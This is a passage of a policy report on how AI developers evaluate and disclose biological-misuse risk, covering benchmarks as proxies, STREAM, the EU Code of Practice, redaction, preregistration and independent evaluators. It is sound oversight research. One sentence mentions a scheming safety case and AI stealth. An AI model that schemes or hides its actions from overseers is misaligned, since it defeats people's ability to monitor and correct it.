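| A sample task with an answer, and how typical it is | Whether the task needs a fact, a diagnosis or a plan, and how hard it is |
| The range of possible scores and the uncertainty in the results | Whether a model could reach the threshold, and whether a difference could be chance |
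| The comparison group's qualifications, time and tools | Whether 45% is a good score |
| The model version, safeguards, tools and number of attempts | Whether a low score could come from poor elicitation |
| The graders' qualifications and how often they agreed | Whether other experts would have given similar marks |
| The threshold, the reason for it and when the developer set it | Whether the developer moved it after seeing the results |
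| The results that would have changed the decision | Whether any plausible result could have changed it |

Developers rarely report what would have changed their decision. McCaslin and colleagues show how to do so with the example of an invented company that writes to the UK and US government institutes before testing begins. The company lists five possible findings, such as a gain of at least 30 percentage points for novices, and says it will raise the model's risk level if three of them occur. Readers can then see how close the model came to the higher risk level, and the company can't easily change its standard afterwards.

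Small details of a test can also change what its result means. In April 2025 OpenAI reported that its o3 model and the older o1 both scored 59% on a version of the Virology Capabilities Test with one correct answer per question. SecureBio, which designed the test, later gave both models a harder version, in which they had to select every correct statement, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) suggests that both models may have reached the ceiling of the easier version. OpenAI did report which version it used, and SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation on which to use, but a reader who saw only the two 59% scores would have missed the improvement.

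### What developers disclosed

In their June 2025 review for Epoch AI, Ho and Berg looked at how eight developers reported tests for biological risk. They found no information published by xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek on whether they had run any. xAI came closest, saying in a draft framework that it had "examined utilizing" four tests. Meta said it had tested Llama 4 but gave almost no details. Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) also lists Meta's report as having minimal detail and no quantitative results.

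The other three developers reported enough for Ho and Berg to count their evaluations:

| Developer and model | Biological evaluations | Benchmarks among them |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | 10 | 4 (40%) |
| OpenAI, o3 and o4-mini | 4 | 2 (50%) |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 | 4 (80%) |

A benchmark here means any set of questions with fixed answers and automatic marking, so these percentages include private as well as public tests. Ho and Berg counted the four parts of LAB-Bench as one evaluation, and counting them separately would raise Anthropic's share from 40% to 54%.

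A high share of benchmarks can help readers. Ho and Berg found that benchmarks were the only evaluations whose results outsiders could interpret clearly, because they usually come with published sample questions. For most other evaluations, readers had to trust the developer.

Information hazards are a good reason to withhold some details, but Ho and Berg also found omissions that such hazards don't seem to explain. Anthropic didn't give the range of possible scores in its acquisition trial. OpenAI described biological red-teaming without saying whether the red-teamers were experts. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta didn't state what score on each test would have worried them.

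Ho and Berg also criticise developers for saying too little about elicitation. This omission is easier to defend. Reed and colleagues note that some of the details could help attackers or be commercially valuable, and they recommend publishing as much as possible and showing the rest to an independent body.

Reed and colleagues compared the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with the STREAM criteria. Of the 23 criteria in their comparison, eight were fully met by at least one report, and another eight were partly met by at least one. No report met any of the remaining seven. None of the three reports gave a sample question, a full account of elicitation, or the results that would have changed its conclusions.

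These three reports were among the most detailed of their time, so most others were probably worse. They also came out before STREAM existed. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti all helped write STREAM, the standard they were applying, but they sent their assessments to the companies for comment before finishing the paper.

Some of the gaps would have been easy to fill. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other papers, Gemini outscored the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. The comparison isn't exact, because the virologists had taken the harder version of the Virology Capabilities Test. But readers couldn't have told from the original report that the model was anywhere near expert level.

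STREAM doesn't cover human uplift trials, and public reporting of those has been poor too. Of the nine assessments in the review by Vaccaro and colleagues, four gave no sample size. Four reported only that the effect wasn't significant, without the figures needed to calculate an uplift ratio. Only one of the nine, by OpenAI, made its data available.

Some later reports, such as Meta's on its Code World Model and Reflection's on Beam, say more about how experts built the tests.

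The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranks OpenAI first for risk assessment because of its broad set of evaluations and its work with a range of outside testers. It gives failing overall grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, three of the four companies that had reported nothing about biology a year earlier. Those grades cover much more than biology, so they don't show whether the three companies have since started biology testing.

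### What the written standards require

STREAM is voluntary. To get full credit for a test, a developer has to say which threat it relates to, why it is a suitable measure, and any major ways it differs from the real activity. But STREAM covers only the quality of reporting. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a report can meet the standard even if its evaluations are "highly flawed", as long as it gives readers enough information to notice. The standard therefore helps only if someone qualified reads the report and the developer has a reason to respond.

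The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has a chapter on safety and security for the most capable models. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the AI Act legally requires developers of these models to evaluate them and gives the European Commission enforcement powers from August 2026. Signing is one way for a developer to show that it complies with the Act.

In January 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a second draft of AI 800-1, its voluntary guidance on misuse risk.

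A fourth document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), deals more directly with proxies. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, made up of nine countries and the EU, wrote it as advice for outside evaluators.

| Document | Binding? | Choice of proxy | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM | No | Explain the threat, why the test is suitable and its main limitations | Report the qualifications of the people who wrote the answer key, graded answers or served as the baseline |
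| EU Code, safety and security chapter | Voluntary, but a way to comply with a binding law | Show that results carry over to real conditions | Include people with relevant domain knowledge, and normally outside evaluators |
| NIST AI 800-1 | No, a draft | Relate measurements to specific threats | Use experts to identify threats and probe models |
| International Network's advice | No | Record how the test relates to the capability, with evidence | Use experts to help show the relationship |

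The EU Code comes closest to making a poor proxy a breach of the rules. According to the Network, it requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. External validity means that test results also hold in real conditions. Nobody can demonstrate this directly for growing a pandemic virus, so regulators will have to decide what indirect evidence is enough. Requiring laboratory trials would demand evidence that few developers currently have, but if regulators accept a virologist's paragraph saying that the questions look realistic, the requirement will add little to STREAM.

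The Network's advice is more specific. It says evaluators should record whether each benchmark measures the capability directly, is only conceptually related to it, or predicts a later outcome. If the benchmark is only conceptually related, they should use threat models and subject experts to build evidence for the connection. The Network also warns that evaluators who want automatic marking may end up testing whatever a computer can score, which can produce a bad proxy. But its advice doesn't cover laboratory uplift trials, expert assessments or the interpretation of results, so evaluators can't use it to decide whether a given score should count as dangerous.

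Barnett and Thiergart want regulation to go further, by requiring developers to justify their assumptions about proxies to outside experts and stopping some AI development if the justification is inadequate. Barnett and Thiergart don't see how anyone could currently justify these assumptions for AI systems acting on their own, so a strict version of this rule could halt work on any system that might be dangerous when acting on its own. Whether that counts for or against the rule depends on how likely one thinks such a system is to cause a catastrophe.

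### Keeping hazardous details private

To judge a proxy, a reader needs to know why the evaluators think a particular step stops attackers. That information could also help attackers, so the details most useful for judging content evidence can also be the most hazardous to publish.

Redacting reports solves part of this problem. McCaslin and colleagues give an invented sample question with the pathogen and the important technical terms blacked out. A reader can still see that the question asks for a long written protocol, is of about average difficulty, and needs an answer of roughly a certain length, but can't tell whether the blacked-out step would hinder an attacker.

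Someone with access to the full question can check that. STREAM lets a developer withhold hazardous details if it shows them to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and that party makes a statement about them for the public report. If the institute confirms only that it received the questions, readers learn very little about the proxy. The institute could tell them much more, without revealing the steps, by reporting that two virologists compared the questions with the threat pathway and found no major step missing.

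The Canadian AI Safety Institute takes a similar position in a paper that UK AISI summarises. It argues that evaluators should be as transparent as possible about an evaluation's purpose and methods, but withhold sensitive biological and cyber material and techniques for bypassing safeguards.

Ho and Berg note that outsiders rarely know how one company's model would do on another company's private test. If an independent body held the questions and ran them on every company's models, the scores would be comparable without anyone having to publish the questions.

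SecureBio already holds private tests and runs them for developers. It doesn't share the answers and reports only overall scores, so a company can't work out which questions to train its model on. It also keeps a separate set of tasks that it shares with nobody outside, and compares models' scores on the two sets. If a model scores 70% on the ordinary tasks and 50% on the hidden ones, some of the ordinary tasks may have been in its training data. With 100 tasks in each set, the 95% confidence interval for this 20-point gap would be about 7 to 33 points. With only 30 in each, it would be about -4 to 44, so the gap could easily be due to chance. This check can detect leaked questions, but a hidden test can still be a poor proxy.

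Preregistration guards against choosing the evidence after seeing the results. Suppose a dangerous model has a 20% chance of getting a reassuring score on any one test, and the developer runs five independent tests. The chance of at least one reassuring score is 67%, and a developer that picks its main test afterwards could use that score to make the model look safe. If the developer had named its main test in advance, the chance of a reassuring score on that test would be 20%.

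Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that national AI institutes keep secure registers for this purpose. Researchers would deposit their plans there, and independent reviewers would examine the methods before data collection began. If a reviewer thought a laboratory proxy task was too easy or covered the wrong step, the researchers could still change it. Journal referees usually see a study after the money has been spent.

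### Who chooses the tests

A developer can do everything above and still choose tasks that its model happens to fail, which is the bias safety case researchers warn about. At a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Rumman Chowdhury, head of the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, objected that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves".

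Hiring an outside tester solves this only if the tester can choose the tasks. A laboratory that accurately repeats a developer's multiple-choice test will confirm the score, but the test may still have little to do with growing a virus. The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the developers' own industry body, says outside assessments may confirm a developer's evaluations, make the methods more independent, or add expertise. Confirmation is the easiest of these to arrange but does the least to test the developer's choice of proxy.

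SecureBio's rules cover the choice of tasks. They follow AEF-1, a standard that SecureBio helped write with other members of the AI Evaluator Forum. SecureBio chooses its own methods, asks for versions of the model without safeguards, and says in its public report if it didn't get enough access. Developers can ask it to remove confidential business information but can't remove unfavourable results. SecureBio accepts money from some companies to cover its costs, but never on terms that depend on the findings.

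SecureBio also designs many of the tests, including the Virology Capabilities Test, so an independent group would have to check whether those tests are good proxies. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, but companies give it free access to their models. A company could end that access, which may make METR less independent.

Outside reviewers sometimes question the proxies themselves. For example, the reviewers of Google DeepMind's scheming safety case looked for disasters that hadn't required stealth, which was more useful than rerunning the company's stealth tests.

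In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to let outside evaluators work inside them and committed Anthropic to doing so. Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company would match the commitment. An evaluator inside a company could see which tests the company left out of its public report and ask why. But working there doesn't give an evaluator the right to add a test, publish a disagreement or see the threat models, so the agreements need to include those rights explicitly. A modest agreement would let evaluators add one test of their choice to each assessment and publish the result.

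Audits under Illinois law start in 2028. How much they reveal about proxies will depend on what auditors must examine. If they check only whether a company followed its own safety framework, a company that promised a weak virology test and ran it properly would pass. To identify the test as weak, an auditor would need a virologist on the team and the authority to say that the company should have tested something else.
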